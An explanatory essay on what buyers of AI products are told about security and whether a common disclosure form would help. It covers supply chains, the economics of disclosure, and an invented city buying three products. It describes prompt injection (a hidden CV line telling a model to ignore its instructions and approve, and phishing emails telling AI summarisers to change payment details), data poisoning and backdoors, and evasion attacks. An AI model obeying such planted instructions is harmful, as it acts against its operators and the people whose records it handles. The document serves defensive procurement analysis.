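# Standardised security disclosure for purchasing AI systems

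## What buyers of AI are told about security

Security disclosure is the information that a vendor or model developer gives buyers of artificial intelligence (AI) products about how attackers could compromise a product, what protects it and what has already gone wrong. Buyers depend on it because they can rarely inspect a model themselves. It has no standard format, so one vendor may publish a long technical report while a competitor fills in a spreadsheet, and the two may use the same word for different things. One proposed remedy is a common form with the same questions, definitions and format for every vendor.

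There are several kinds of AI product, and people disagree about the boundaries between them. A predictive model outputs a score, class or forecast from input data, such as the likelihood that an insurance claim is fraudulent. A large language model (LLM) generates text or code in response to text and other inputs. An agent uses an LLM to choose and carry out actions through software tools, such as sending an email or changing a database record.

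Public contracts give a rough idea of how much attention security gets when organisations buy AI systems. Jae Yeon Kim and Aniket Kesari analysed state AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah for the Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026). They classed 77% of the provisions as standard boilerplate and found that 3.0% addressed cybersecurity. The share of clauses is a rough measure, since one well-drafted clause can do more than ten vague ones. Kim and Kesari also found that states acquire AI by renewing older technology contracts that now include AI features, so an agency can end up with an AI product without having asked any questions about AI.

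### The supply chain and who knows what

The model developer trains the model. The vendor sells the product to the buyer and often builds it on another organisation's model. An integrator, which may be the vendor, a consultancy or the buyer's own IT department, connects the product to mailboxes, databases and user accounts. The buyer then uses it in its work. One company can fill several roles. For example, a firm that trains a fraud-detection model and sells it directly is both developer and vendor.

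Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) observe in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that organisations divide the work of building generative AI systems among themselves more than they do for predictive AI. A small number of developers train general-purpose models, often on data from across the internet, and many other companies adapt those models or build software around them. A weakness in a general-purpose model can therefore affect many products, and each product can add weaknesses of its own.

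Knowledge is scattered in the same way. The developer knows what went into the training data and which attacks succeeded in its own tests. The vendor knows what instructions it adds to the model, how it trained the model further and which tools it gives the model, but it may know little more about the original training data than the buyer does. The integrator knows which accounts and permissions the product holds. Only the buyer knows how sensitive the records are and what harm a wrong output would do. Fully answering a question such as whether a stranger's email could cause the product to alter a record requires facts from all four.

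### Disclosure to buyers and the reporting of vulnerabilities

Security disclosure to buyers goes from seller to customer, usually before they sign a contract, and covers a product's general exposure and defences whether or not anyone has just found a flaw. In computer security, "disclosure" also has an older meaning, in which a researcher who finds a flaw in a program reports it privately to the maker, waits an agreed time for a fix and then publishes it. A public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), has collected such flaws since 1999.

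An empty CVE record is weak evidence that an AI product is safe, so checking the CVE catalogue is a poor substitute for asking the seller questions. Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give several reasons why the catalogue works badly for AI. A typical CVE entry concerns a defect in a particular piece of code, which the maker can correct, whereas attacks on AI tend to work against whole families of models and often have no reliable fix. It can also be impossible to prove whether bad data, a reused model or faulty code let the attacker in. Since virtually every model has known weaknesses, they want reports to concentrate on the ones that attackers actually exploit. They also note that people tend to assume security is another team's responsibility, and that the uncertain origin of a flaw in AI makes it easier to pass the problem along.

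### How attackers target AI products

Prompt injection is an attack that places instructions in text a language model reads, so that the model acts against the wishes of its operator or user. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiting tool. The tool instructs a model to score whether a CV meets the requirements, then adds the CV. The candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application. The model receives all this as one stretch of text and predicts what comes next, and nothing inside it enforces a boundary between command and data. Databases had a similar problem, SQL injection, which programmers solved with parameterised queries that prevent the database from ever executing user input as a command. David C thinks there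 is a good chance that language models will never get an equivalent. Filters and special training lower the odds of a successful attack, but designers still have to limit the damage a model can do when an attack succeeds.

A poisoning attack corrupts the data a model learns from. The attacker may want to make the model worse in general or to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a trigger such as an odd phrase. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker would need to control a percentage of the training data, which made the largest models look hardest to poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports tests on models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), trained on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, or word fragments. The attack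 needed a near-constant number of poisoned documents at every size. The largest dataset was about 43 times the smallest, so the necessary share of poisoned text fell by roughly that factor. The same pattern held for fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular use. Vassilev and colleagues list only a few documented cases outside the laboratory, and these involved products that kept learning after release. Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than a day in 2016, and at about the same time attackers sent millions of emails to mistrain Gmail's spam filter.

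Predictive models are also open to evasion, in which an attacker crafts an input so that the model misjudges it. In experiments, the change can be too slight for a person to notice, and an attacker who sees only the model's outputs typically needs fewer than a thousand tries. Real attackers often use cruder methods. The company ID.me ran face recognition checks for several US state workforce agencies, and in the second half of 2020 it found more than 80,000 attempts to fool them. People wore masks, or submitted deepfakes or pictures of someone else, to claim pandemic unemployment benefits. Federal prosecutors later said that a New Jersey man had used various wigs to get fake driving licences past the same service, as part of a $2.5 million fraud. Developers can harden a model by training it on manipulated examples, but Vassilev and colleagues warn that this usually makes it somewhat less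 accurate on ordinary inputs, so a buyer would want to know how the vendor balanced robustness against accuracy.

Extraction attacks obtain information that a product should keep confidential. Some target training data. A language model may complete a sentence with a real phone number that it memorised, and an attacker can sometimes work out whether a person's record was in the training set, which can itself reveal a diagnosis if the set covers patients with a rare disease. Other attacks target the model. An attacker who collects enough answers can build a working imitation, then study it to find inputs that fool the original. If a product looks up documents to answer questions, an attacker may be able to get their text just by asking for it. One defence, differential privacy, mathematically limits what an attacker can learn about any single training record. It doesn't guarantee protection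 against copying the model, so a vendor that reports using it has addressed only part of the problem.

Attackers can also get in through components that the vendor did not make. Like other software, an AI product inherits flaws from the libraries it uses, but it also includes datasets, models and plug-ins from other suppliers. An attacker can publish a useful model that contains a backdoor and wait for companies to build on it. Researchers have shown that such backdoors can survive both a customer's fine-tuning and additional safety training. The vendor may then sell a compromised product without knowing it.

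### What ordinary security questions miss

Most large organisations already ask software suppliers whether they encrypt data, restrict access, scan for known vulnerabilities and install patches promptly. Those questions still matter for AI products, which run on ordinary servers and suffer the same break-ins as other software. But a buyer who received truthful, satisfactory answers to all of them would still know little about how well the product resists the attacks above.

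A buyer who asks about patching assumes that a patch exists, but there is none for prompt injection. If the buyer asks whether the product guards against injection, a vendor with well-built database queries may say yes and mean SQL injection. David C has noticed many security professionals with web experience confusing the two. Scanning helps with some supply chain risks, but Vassilev and colleagues write that finding a poisoned model requires new approaches, and the ones they describe are still proposals. Access controls keep out people without an account, but they don't stop a claimant who shapes a false claim to look honest or an employee who asks an assistant for a colleague's file, because both are using the product in the normal way. The buyer learns more by asking whose text or data reaches the model, and what the product can do once the model has read it.

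### The documents a buyer may receive

Answers reach the buyer in five main kinds of document.

| Document | Who produces it | What a buyer uses it for |
|---|---|---|
| Model card or system card | The developer | Learning a model's uses, tests, limits and safeguards |
| Questionnaire | The buyer, or a group of buyers, writes the questions and the vendor answers | Getting facts about this product in this setting |
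| Bill of materials for AI (AIBOM) | The vendor, with information from its suppliers | Seeing which models, datasets, software and services are inside |
| Attestation | The vendor, over a signature | Having a named party state that the product meets set requirements |
| Independent report | An outside auditor or tester | Checking whether a vendor's claim is true |

The same model can be used in many products, so its model card cannot cover what each vendor did with it. Vendors can describe that in a questionnaire, such as the AI FactSheet from the GovAI Coalition, a group of mostly US public agencies. Bills of materials differ in the fields they contain, but Bieringer and colleagues see them as a way to trace a weakness from one company's product into another's. An attestation may add no technical facts, but it records who made the claim, which matters if the claim turns out to be false.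 Of the five, only the independent report provides assurance, meaning evidence from someone other than the vendor. The buyer should still ask how much access the tester had and whether the tested version is the one on sale.

### Where model cards and supplier declarations came from

Researchers at Google and at IBM each posted an influential proposal in 2018, mainly to address problems other than security. Both groups had presented or revised their work by early 2019.

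*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) was written in response to evidence that commercial face recognition made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on other people. Buyers could not see this in advance because developers published little about how a model performed for different groups. The paper proposes a card of one to two pages, intended to let people compare models before adopting one. Its nine sections are model details, intended use, relevant factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative results, ethical considerations, and caveats with recommendations. None of them is about attacks, so a developer can follow the original template faithfully and leave security out.

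*FactSheets*, from an IBM group (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018), came closer to what a buyer needs. It borrowed the supplier's declaration of conformity, which telecommunications and transport companies already used. In these declarations, a supplier gives written assurance that a product meets specified requirements, usually based on its own tests. The proposed FactSheet covers the finished service instead of the model alone, partly because a service may combine several models and partly because safe components can form an unsafe system. Ideally, other organisations that supply components would provide their own FactSheets for the vendor to include.

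The FactSheet's security section begins with the question of how someone could attack or abuse the service. Further questions cover the protection of user data, tests against adversarial attacks and plans for handling a breach. Prompt injection does not appear because the term dates from 2022, after the FactSheet was proposed. A larger weakness is that "Proprietary" counts as a valid answer. In a sample FactSheet for a fictitious fingerprint service, the supplier gives that answer when asked how it monitors the service for declining performance. Arnold and colleagues accepted some secrecy in exchange for voluntary participation. They gave the example of a vendor of fraud detection for health insurance claims that withholds its algorithm but names the general class of method and supplies sample outputs with explanations. However, they argued that suppliers should not choose their own metrics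 and test conditions, because they may pick flattering ones. They also expected that high-stakes and public-sector uses might eventually need third-party certification.

### An invented case: a city buys three products

A hypothetical city runs a benefits office and wants to buy three AI products from three vendors.

Product A is a predictive model that scores benefit claims for fraud. The vendor trained it on past claims and retrains it every year on the city's latest decisions. Investigators review the claims with the highest scores. Fraudsters have a strong incentive to learn what lowers a score, as the ID.me episode suggests. The yearly retraining gives them a second way to exploit the model, because false claims that go undetected become examples of honest ones. The vendor does not want to reveal which features drive the score. It has a commercial motive, but a published scoring rule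 would also help people cheat.

Product B is an LLM assistant that answers employees' questions by searching the city's internal documents, including personnel files and legal advice. Its vendor built it on a model that another company trained and hosts. The city's main worry is that employees could obtain text from files they have no right to open. The vendor can explain how the search respects file permissions. The city also needs to know what happens to text that reaches the model developer's servers, which the developer can explain better than the vendor.

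Product C is an agent that reads email sent to the benefits office and updates residents' records. An integrator will connect it to the mailbox and the records database. Anyone who knows the office's email address can send text to the model. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Barracuda had analysed real phishing emails with hidden instructions for AI assistants. The sample message came from a public-sector domain, which helped it past filters that judge senders by reputation. Another example was an invoice email with hidden instructions for the AI summarising it to add a fake priority task changing a supplier's payment details. Barracuda did not state how widespread the campaign was. Researchers have easily found other ways to attack agents. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported that four teams broke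 AI agents in four different ways within ten days.

David C passes on a rule for such systems: when a language model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. The rule is hard to apply to product C because the city is buying the agent to edit records after reading emails that strangers send to the benefits office, and those strangers have no right to edit the records database. Some changes will have to wait for an employee's approval. Before signing, the city needs the vendor to specify which changes those are and what enforces the wait if an email has deceived the model.

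## Whether to ask for a common form: arguments for and against

Every buyer, including the city, can use its own words to ask the vendor of product C about emails and changes to records. Agreeing on a common form would limit that freedom. The economic argument for a common form starts from how markets work when buyers cannot judge quality. The main theoretical argument against it is that good vendors may volunteer what buyers need to know.

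### How secure products can lose

In *The Market for "Lemons"*, George Akerlof (1970) showed how good products can disappear from a market in which only sellers can judge quality. The owner of a used car knows whether it is a bad one, or "lemon", but a buyer cannot tell. Suppose buyers of AI products value a secure product at $100,000 and an insecure one at $40,000, and half the products on sale are secure. A secure product costs $80,000 to supply and an insecure one costs $30,000.

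Buyers who cannot tell secure products from insecure ones offer the average value, 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 40 = 70. Vendors of secure products would lose 10 on every sale at that price, so they leave the market. Buyers then realise that only insecure products remain and cut their offers to 40, which still leaves the vendors of those products a profit. A buyer would have paid 90 for a secure product and its vendor would have accepted, but the vendor could not prove that the product was secure. Each lost sale wastes 20, the difference between the secure product's value and its cost.

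Secure vendors can survive if there are enough of them. When a share *s* of the products is secure, buyers offer 40 + 60*s*, which reaches 80 only if *s* is at least two-thirds. But a single vendor that improves its security barely raises the price buyers offer, and its competitors share the benefit, so it has little reason to improve.

Buyers who dislike risk will offer even less. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, value an AI investment as its expected value minus λσ, where σ is the standard deviation of the possible outcomes and λ measures the buyer's aversion to risk. In the example σ is 30, so a buyer with a λ of 0.2 would offer 64 instead of 70. About three-quarters of products would then have to be secure for the secure vendors to stay in the market.

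With many grades of quality, a market can disappear. Akerlof imagined cars whose quality ranges evenly from 0 to 2, with owners who value each car at its quality and buyers who value it at one and a half times that. At any price *p* up to 2, only owners of cars with a quality below *p* will sell, so the average car on offer has a quality of *p*/2. Buyers value that car at only three-quarters of *p*, so no cars are sold, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

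Akerlof described several ways markets cope with buyers' uncertainty about quality. These include guarantees, which move the risk to the seller; brand names, which let disappointed customers retaliate by buying elsewhere next time; and licences and diplomas. AI vendors already use some of these. According to Tomei and colleagues, AI service providers have resorted to offering unlimited indemnities to keep up their sales. A common form would be another such device, and it has to offer something that an indemnity or a brand name does not.

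### Why better information may not be enough

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Ross Anderson applied the lemons model to computer security. People in the field often complained that bad security products drove out good ones, and he thought buyers' ignorance explained much of this. In *Information Security Economics*, he and Tyler Moore later gave the example of antivirus software, where a customer who can't tell a good $20 product from a poor $10 one might as well buy the cheaper one. This pushes every seller to cut costs.

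Anderson also wrote that managers often buy products they know are mediocre from a big supplier, because they are unlikely to be fired for it if things go wrong. No form can fix this problem, since a procurement officer with perfect information about two products could still pick the worse one if that choice is safer for the officer's career. He argued more generally that security suffers when the people who could protect a system don't bear the cost of its failure. When American bank customers disputed a cash machine withdrawal, the bank had to prove them wrong. In Britain, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. British banks became careless and suffered more fraud than American ones, although they spent more on security.

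The lemons model also assumes that the seller knows the quality of the product. Anderson and Moore doubt that this always holds for software, since even the vendor may not know how secure its code is. *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010), a blog post on Financial Cryptography, argues that sellers of security are as ill-informed as buyers, which creates a market for "silver bullets". It cites a survey in which nearly every company rated its security controls as equally effective, although the number and cost of incidents varied widely. The post concedes that the survey doesn't show which model is right.

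Both models probably describe part of the AI market. The vendor of product C knows whether its agent can change a resident's bank details without approval, but not how many undiscovered ways there are to deceive the agent. A vendor asked whether its product is secure would therefore be guessing, but it can truthfully report which attacks it has tried and how often they worked. It would also be useful for the vendor to say what it has not tested.

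### Why good vendors might disclose anyway

In 1981, two economists published versions of an argument that seems to make a common form unnecessary. Suppose that five vendors have products worth 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20 to a buyer, and that each can prove its product's value for free. If no vendor discloses, the buyer offers the average, 60. The two best vendors can get more by disclosing, so they do. The remaining three products average 40, so the vendor at 60 has reason to disclose. That leaves an average of 30, so the vendor at 40 discloses too. Economists call this process unravelling, and it ends with only the worst vendor silent, which lets the buyer infer that its product is worth 20.

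*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) showed that voluntary disclosure works even when there is only one seller. In its example, a merchant sells apples in closed boxes that can hold up to 100. The merchant may say as little as he likes but may not lie. If he says that a box holds at least six apples, a shrewd customer concludes that it holds exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven". If he says nothing, the customer assumes that the box is empty. The merchant therefore does best by giving the true number, and a law that compels disclosure would add nothing to a law against lying. The single-seller case matters for AI because, as Grossman observed, buyers know least about new products, and a new product often has only one seller.

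*Private Information, Adverse Selection and Market Failure* (Autor, 2004) calls unravelling roughly the inverse of the lemons result. Good products lower the price of bad ones when sellers can prove quality, and the reverse happens when they cannot. Which of these happens depends on several conditions.

Sellers must tell the truth, although they may be vague or silent. They must also know their product's quality, and buyers must know that they know it. Otherwise, a seller might be silent only because it doesn't know the quality. For example, if a vendor has never tested its assistant against prompt injection, the buyer can't distinguish its silence from that of a vendor with terrible results.

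Communicating and verifying the facts must cost next to nothing. Grossman contrasted the weight of a diamond, which anyone with scales can check, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague to check. "Robust against prompt injection" is similarly vague. "An employee must approve every change to a bank account" is closer to the diamond's weight, since the city can try to change an account in a test system. Grossman thought that a warranty could replace disclosure where quality is hard to verify but failure is easy to see, as when a car breaks down. A security warranty is a weaker substitute because the victim of a quiet theft of personnel files may never notice it.

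Autor worked out what happens when proof costs money. In his example, paintings are worth up to $100,000 to their owners and 50% more to buyers, but only an appraisal, which costs $5,000, can prove a painting's value. Owners whose paintings are worth less than $10,000 to them don't pay for an appraisal because the gain from a sale would not cover the fee, and nobody buys their paintings. In the AI example above, a secure vendor earns at most 20 on a sale, so it will not disclose if proof costs more than 20 per sale.

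Finally, buyers must be sceptical and able to notice when something is missing. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) modelled a salesman who may conceal any of his data about a product but may not misreport it. The salesman discloses everything if communication is free and the buyer can detect any withholding, because the buyer then assumes the worst about whatever is missing. AI buyers often can't detect it. City officials who have never heard of data poisoning will not notice that a vendor's report omits the subject. A common form helps here even if nobody is obliged to complete it, because a blank next to a question about poisoning lets a novice see an omission that an expert would have noticed without the form.

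### A laboratory test of silence

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested whether people treat silence with suspicion. One participant, the sender, learned a secret number and chose whether to reveal it to a second participant, the receiver. Senders could keep quiet but could not lie, and revealing the number was free. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, while senders earned more when the receiver guessed high, much as a vendor profits when a buyer overrates its product. Receivers knew which numbers were possible and that the sender had seen the real one.

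This design met every condition except the receiver's scepticism, which was under test. If the numbers run from 1 to 5, for example, a fully sceptical receiver treats silence as a 1, and every sender with a higher number does better by revealing it. If the receiver instead guesses 2.5, a sender with a 2 does better by keeping quiet.

Senders revealed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence. The researchers also asked participants what they expected of each other. Senders predicted receivers' reactions accurately on average, and those who expected gullible receivers withheld more. In a VoxEU article about an earlier version of the paper, the three economists wrote that their further experiments pointed to receivers' mistakes as a likelier explanation than risk aversion, social preferences or random errors. Receivers had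 trouble anticipating what senders would do and working out what silence implied.

Receivers did better when they learned the true number after each round. Buyers of AI seldom get that kind of feedback. A product may go years without a known serious attack because it is secure, because nobody has tried to attack it, or because nobody has noticed an attack. Procurement officers have more time and better advice than the receivers in the laboratory, so they may be more suspicious, but vendors also have many more ways to be vague. The experiment is good evidence against relying on unravelling alone. It doesn't show how much a common form would help, because it didn't test one.

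### What answering everyone separately costs

A common form could also save work. In *Driving AI Transparency*, a policy memo in favour of bills of materials for AI, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) argue that organisations without a shared understanding have to rely on bespoke approaches, which add complexity and inefficiency. The saving depends on how many buyers a vendor deals with and how many extra questions those buyers ask. The following figures are assumptions that show how the two interact.

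Suppose a vendor needs 20 hours to answer each buyer's questionnaire, while completing a common form and keeping it up to date takes 100 hours a year. Each buyer that accepts the form still has a few questions about its own setting, which take the vendor 4 hours to answer. A vendor with *n* interested buyers a year then spends 20*n* hours under the present system and 100 + 4*n* hours with the common form.

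| Interested buyers a year | Separate questionnaires | Common form | Hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 120 | −20 |
| 20 | 400 | 180 | 220 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 500 | 1,500 |

The common form starts to save a vendor time at the seventh buyer. A vendor with 100 interested buyers saves three-quarters of its effort if each buyer adds only 4 hours of extra questions. If each adds 16 hours, the vendor works 1,700 hours and saves just 15%. If buyers demand the common form and also keep their old questionnaires, the vendor's workload rises to 2,100 hours.

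The saving also affects the market for lemons. Suppose that an hour costs $100 and that the vendor wins one in five of the contracts it competes for. Answering separate questionnaires then costs $10,000 per sale, which is half of the maximum of $20,000 that a secure vendor could earn in the earlier example. With a common form and 100 interested buyers, the cost falls to $2,500 per sale. Some secure vendors could then afford to prove their quality when they could not before.

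A common form saves buyers less work than it saves vendors. A city that sends the same questionnaire to four bidders already gets comparable answers, so the form mostly saves it the work of writing the questions. The form helps more if a buyer has no questionnaire and would otherwise have to compare four vendors' brochures. It helps small buyers most if they are without the expertise to know what to ask or the bargaining power to insist on a reply.

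### Would buyers use the information?

Experiments on security labels for connected household devices offer some evidence. Johnson, Blythe and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of IoT security labelling on consumer product choice and willingness to pay*, asked people to choose between devices that differed in label, functionality and price, and estimated from their choices how much each feature was worth to them. People were more likely to choose a device with a label than one without, unless the label implied weak security. They would generally pay the most for better functionality, but with two of the labels they would pay as much for security.

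A manufacturer with poor security gained no clear advantage from admitting it, so under a voluntary scheme it might as well leave the label off. This fits what Jin and colleagues found about non-disclosure. If the weakest vendors can opt out without much penalty, buyers may have to insist on the form to learn anything about their security.

People in a choice experiment aren't spending their own money, so they may overstate how much they care about security. In *Are Consumers Willing to Pay for Security and Privacy of IoT Devices?*, Emami-Naeini and colleagues (2023) addressed this by giving 180 online participants a financial incentive to state their preferences honestly. The participants were still willing to pay significantly more for better security and privacy practices. They most valued having the company store their data without identifying them, and least valued multi-factor authentication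 (a second proof of identity besides a password), mainly because they found it inconvenient. Most security professionals would recommend multi-factor authentication, so willingness to pay is a poor guide to which questions belong on a form.

These results show that ordinary people can use brief security information when it sits next to the price. They don't show how much a city would pay for a safer agent. Information should be more useful to an institution than to a shopper, because an institution can employ specialists, demand evidence and write the answers into a contract. But an institution's staff may have less reason to act on it. A shopper who picks a bad camera bears the consequences, while a procurement officer may have changed jobs before a breach. Anderson's managers bought famous names to protect themselves, not because they lacked information.

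### Attackers and trade secrets

Telling buyers how a product can fail may also inform attackers. Anderson and Moore report a 2002 result that eases this worry for ordinary software. Under standard assumptions about how testing makes programs more reliable, opening up a system helps attackers and defenders equally, because defenders can find and remove flaws. This result transfers poorly to prompt injection, which has no complete fix. It also transfers poorly to product A, because a fraudster who learns what lowers the fraud score can use that knowledge at once, while the vendor would have to rebuild part of the model to respond.

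However, secrecy gives limited protection. Anderson imagined a large program with a million bugs, each showing up once in a billion hours of testing. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year would find about one bug a year. A defender with ten thousand times as many hours would find thousands of bugs but probably still miss the one the attacker found. Attackers who can experiment with a product don't need its disclosure form to get in. Without the form, though, a buyer may give the product too much access.

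The sensible compromise is for the common form to include what a buyer needs for its decisions and leave out what an attacker could use as instructions. The city has to know that strangers' emails reach the model in product C and which changes an employee must approve, but not the exact wording that last got past the vendor's filter. On the form, the vendor can describe the type of attack and its success rate. It can show examples it hasn't yet fixed to an outside tester or, under a confidentiality agreement, to the final bidders.

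Trade secrets give even good vendors a reason to stay silent. The IBM FactSheet, for example, allowed "Proprietary" as an answer. A buyer who assumes the worst about every such answer will reject some secure products, while giving every vendor the benefit of the doubt will reward those with something to hide. In either case, unravelling, the process by which each vendor discloses to avoid being taken for a worse one, stops before all vendors have disclosed.

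A vendor can usually report results without revealing its methods. The vendor of the fraud model could state how many manipulated claims got past the model in a test without naming the features it uses. Tomei and colleagues suggest audits as a compromise, with an independent assessor examining what the company will not publish. They cite the video company Zoom, which hired the security firms Trail of Bits and NCC Group after concerns about its encryption. Audits cost money, though, so buyers cannot expect one for every confidential answer.

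### Small vendors and a changing field

Start-ups often lack the staff that large companies have for filling in forms. In the arithmetic above, the vendor with five interested buyers loses 20 hours a year by switching to the common form. Tomei and colleagues make a similar point about American defence procurement, where the resources needed to comply with the rules keep some firms out and may reduce competition. If only established companies have the resources to complete the form, buyers could have fewer secure products to choose from.

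A shorter form addresses most of this. If the vendor with five buyers could complete and maintain a basic version in 30 hours, its total would fall to 50 hours, half of what it spends now. Buyers could then ask for more detail only when a product handles sensitive records or can act on its own. A product's risk depends more on its access than on its vendor's size, so a tiny vendor of an agent like product C should not get the short version just because of its size.

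A lack of disclosure is also hard on small vendors. Buyers who cannot judge quality rely on reputation, which a start-up lacks. Akerlof warned that the private institutions that make up for buyers' ignorance can concentrate power. A small company with a well-designed product has more to gain from a fair comparison than a famous competitor, as long as it can afford to complete the disclosure.

A form can also become outdated. A buyer still using the 2018 FactSheet unchanged would ask careful questions about security but none about prompt injection. Vendors might focus on defending against older attacks because buyers ask about those.

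Friedman and Leiserson want a shared list of contents for AI products, but they warn against requiring one before people agree on what must be in it. Vendors that don't know what will be required may invest too little in transparency, or spend heavily on collecting data that does little to manage risk. They point to the 48 fields that the G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies have proposed. Some of these, such as "security controls", are so open-ended that two organisations could fill them in quite differently. They propose beginning with a small set of achievable items and expanding it, as the makers of software bills of materials did.

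Buyers will want to know which model a product uses, whose text reaches it, what it can do and where the data goes even as attacks change, so those questions should rarely need revision. Questions about particular attacks need a date and a regular review. Each revision takes every vendor time and makes this year's answers harder to compare with last year's, so it would be better to revise only the attack questions, on a fixed schedule.

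### Box-ticking and false comfort

Vendors may learn to satisfy the form instead of improving the product, and the history of security certification gives good reason to expect this. Under the Orange Book, an older American scheme, the government evaluated the products it intended to rely on. Under the later Common Criteria, the vendor chose and paid the evaluator. Anderson wrote that this encouraged vendors to shop around for the most lenient one. He had been involved in about half a dozen disputes over such evaluations, and the approach had not proved satisfactory in any of them. Anderson and Moore later observed that some schemes were so badly run that "approved" products were less secure than products chosen at random.

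Those schemes at least had an evaluator. A vendor fills in a common form itself, so the form alone deserves less trust than a certificate from a competent tester. But vendors can also mislead buyers without any form. Tomei and colleagues cite a catalogue of 43 questionable practices that make AI systems look more capable than they are, none of which amounts to outright research misconduct. A vendor that designs its own report can include only the tests it passed. If a form specifies the test, the number of attempts and the version of the product, the vendor has fewer ways to mislead buyers. Yes-or-no questions are the easiest to game. A vendor that ran ten attempts and one that ran ten thousand can both answer yes to "Do you test for prompt injection?"

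A well-completed form may also make a buyer feel safer than it should. Johnson and colleagues looked for this effect in participants' comments on the labels and found no sign of it. That is mildly reassuring, but the participants were choosing between imaginary gadgets and never had to decide whether to skip an expensive security test because the paperwork looked good.

Anderson also raised a legal danger. Someone who disputes a forged digital signature might persuade a court to order the release of the system's full documentation. If the system has an official certificate, the court may be less willing to do so, and the certificate then harms the person it was supposed to protect. Buyers can reduce both dangers by refusing to turn the answers into an overall grade and by requiring vendors to list what they have not tested. A form that lists several untested areas is unlikely to give anyone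 false confidence.

### The general case against mandated disclosure

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider (2011) argue in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* that mandated disclosure is among the most common and least successful methods of regulation. It works only if lawmakers choose the right information, companies present it well, and the people who receive it read it, understand it and use it to decide better. Ben-Shahar and Schneider think that most people avoid complicated, unfamiliar decisions and usually want advice rather than a mass of data. Individual disclosures also tend to grow longer, and they compete with all the others that a person receives.

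Their main examples are borrowers, patients and consumers, who have neither the training nor the time to study what they receive. A procurement team is paid to read documents and can ask follow-up questions, which removes much of the problem. Their point about quantity still applies. The city already receives model cards, contracts and marketing material for three products, and perhaps one security specialist would have to read a long form as well. Their preference for advice also suggests that small buyers might benefit most if someone else, such as a purchasing consortium that publishes its assessments, read the forms for them.

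Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil had already set out the best reply in *Full Disclosure* (2007), a study of eighteen transparency policies. They accept that disclosure often fails, but find that it can work when the information fits into decisions people already make. Customers have to notice it and change what they buy, and companies have to notice the change and improve. One of their best-known examples is Los Angeles County, where restaurants display a hygiene grade at the entrance, so diners see it while deciding whether to go in.

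The evidence for that example has weakened. Jin and Leslie (2003) estimated that the grades reduced hospital admissions for food poisoning by 20%. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) reanalysed the case with better data, and the effect did not hold up. Southern California had suffered a large salmonella outbreak before the grades came in, and admissions later fell by similar amounts in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading. Fung, Graham and Weil's account of when disclosure works remains plausible, but its most famous example is no longer good evidence that disclosure improves safety.

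Buyers can still use their account to shorten a form by cutting questions whose answers would not change a decision. For each product, the city decides whether to shortlist it, what to pay, what to put in the contract and how much access to grant. If the vendor of product C says that its agent can change bank details without approval, the city can refuse to let the agent edit those fields. The number of parameters in the underlying model will not change any of these decisions, so the city can drop that question.

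## Describing the product: predictive models, language models and agents

A disclosure form should only include questions whose answers could change a buyer's decision, and every vendor needs to understand them in the same way. Current standards and glossaries define "agent", "robustness", "prompt injection" and "incident" in conflicting ways, often because they were written for different kinds of product. If the city used these terms without defining them, it couldn't compare vendors' answers, even if they were honest.

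### Four ways to sort the same products

Vassilev and colleagues divide AI into predictive and generative systems and give each type of attack a code. Their predictive list has 15 codes and their generative list has 13, but only five appear on both. Three of the five are forms of training-data poisoning. The others are membership inference, which reveals whether a person's record was in the training data, and tampering with a model in the supply chain. Evasion, a central threat to product A, appears only on the predictive list, and prompt injection appears only on the generative one. They class agents as generative AI and don't give them a separate list.

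The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes one list of ten risks for LLM applications and another for agents. SC Media reported that the 2026 list for LLM applications includes prompt injection, excessive agency and misinformation. The agent list, as it appears in FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, includes the poisoning of an agent's memory and insecure communication between agents.

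NIST, the standards agency that published the taxonomy, is also preparing control overlays, which are sets of security controls for particular uses of AI. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS)* proposes overlays for assistants built on language models, predictive systems, single agents, groups of agents, and AI development. The European Union's AI Act distinguishes models from systems, giving some duties to providers of general-purpose models and others to providers of AI systems. Under the Act, a model becomes a system only when someone adds other components, such as a user interface.

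| Scheme | Product A (fraud score) | Product B (document assistant) | Product C (email agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's taxonomy | Predictive AI | Generative AI | Generative AI |
| NIST's planned overlays | Predictive system | Assistant | Single agent |
| OWASP's two lists | Neither | LLM applications | Both |
| EU AI Act | System | System on a general-purpose model | System, probably on a general-purpose model |

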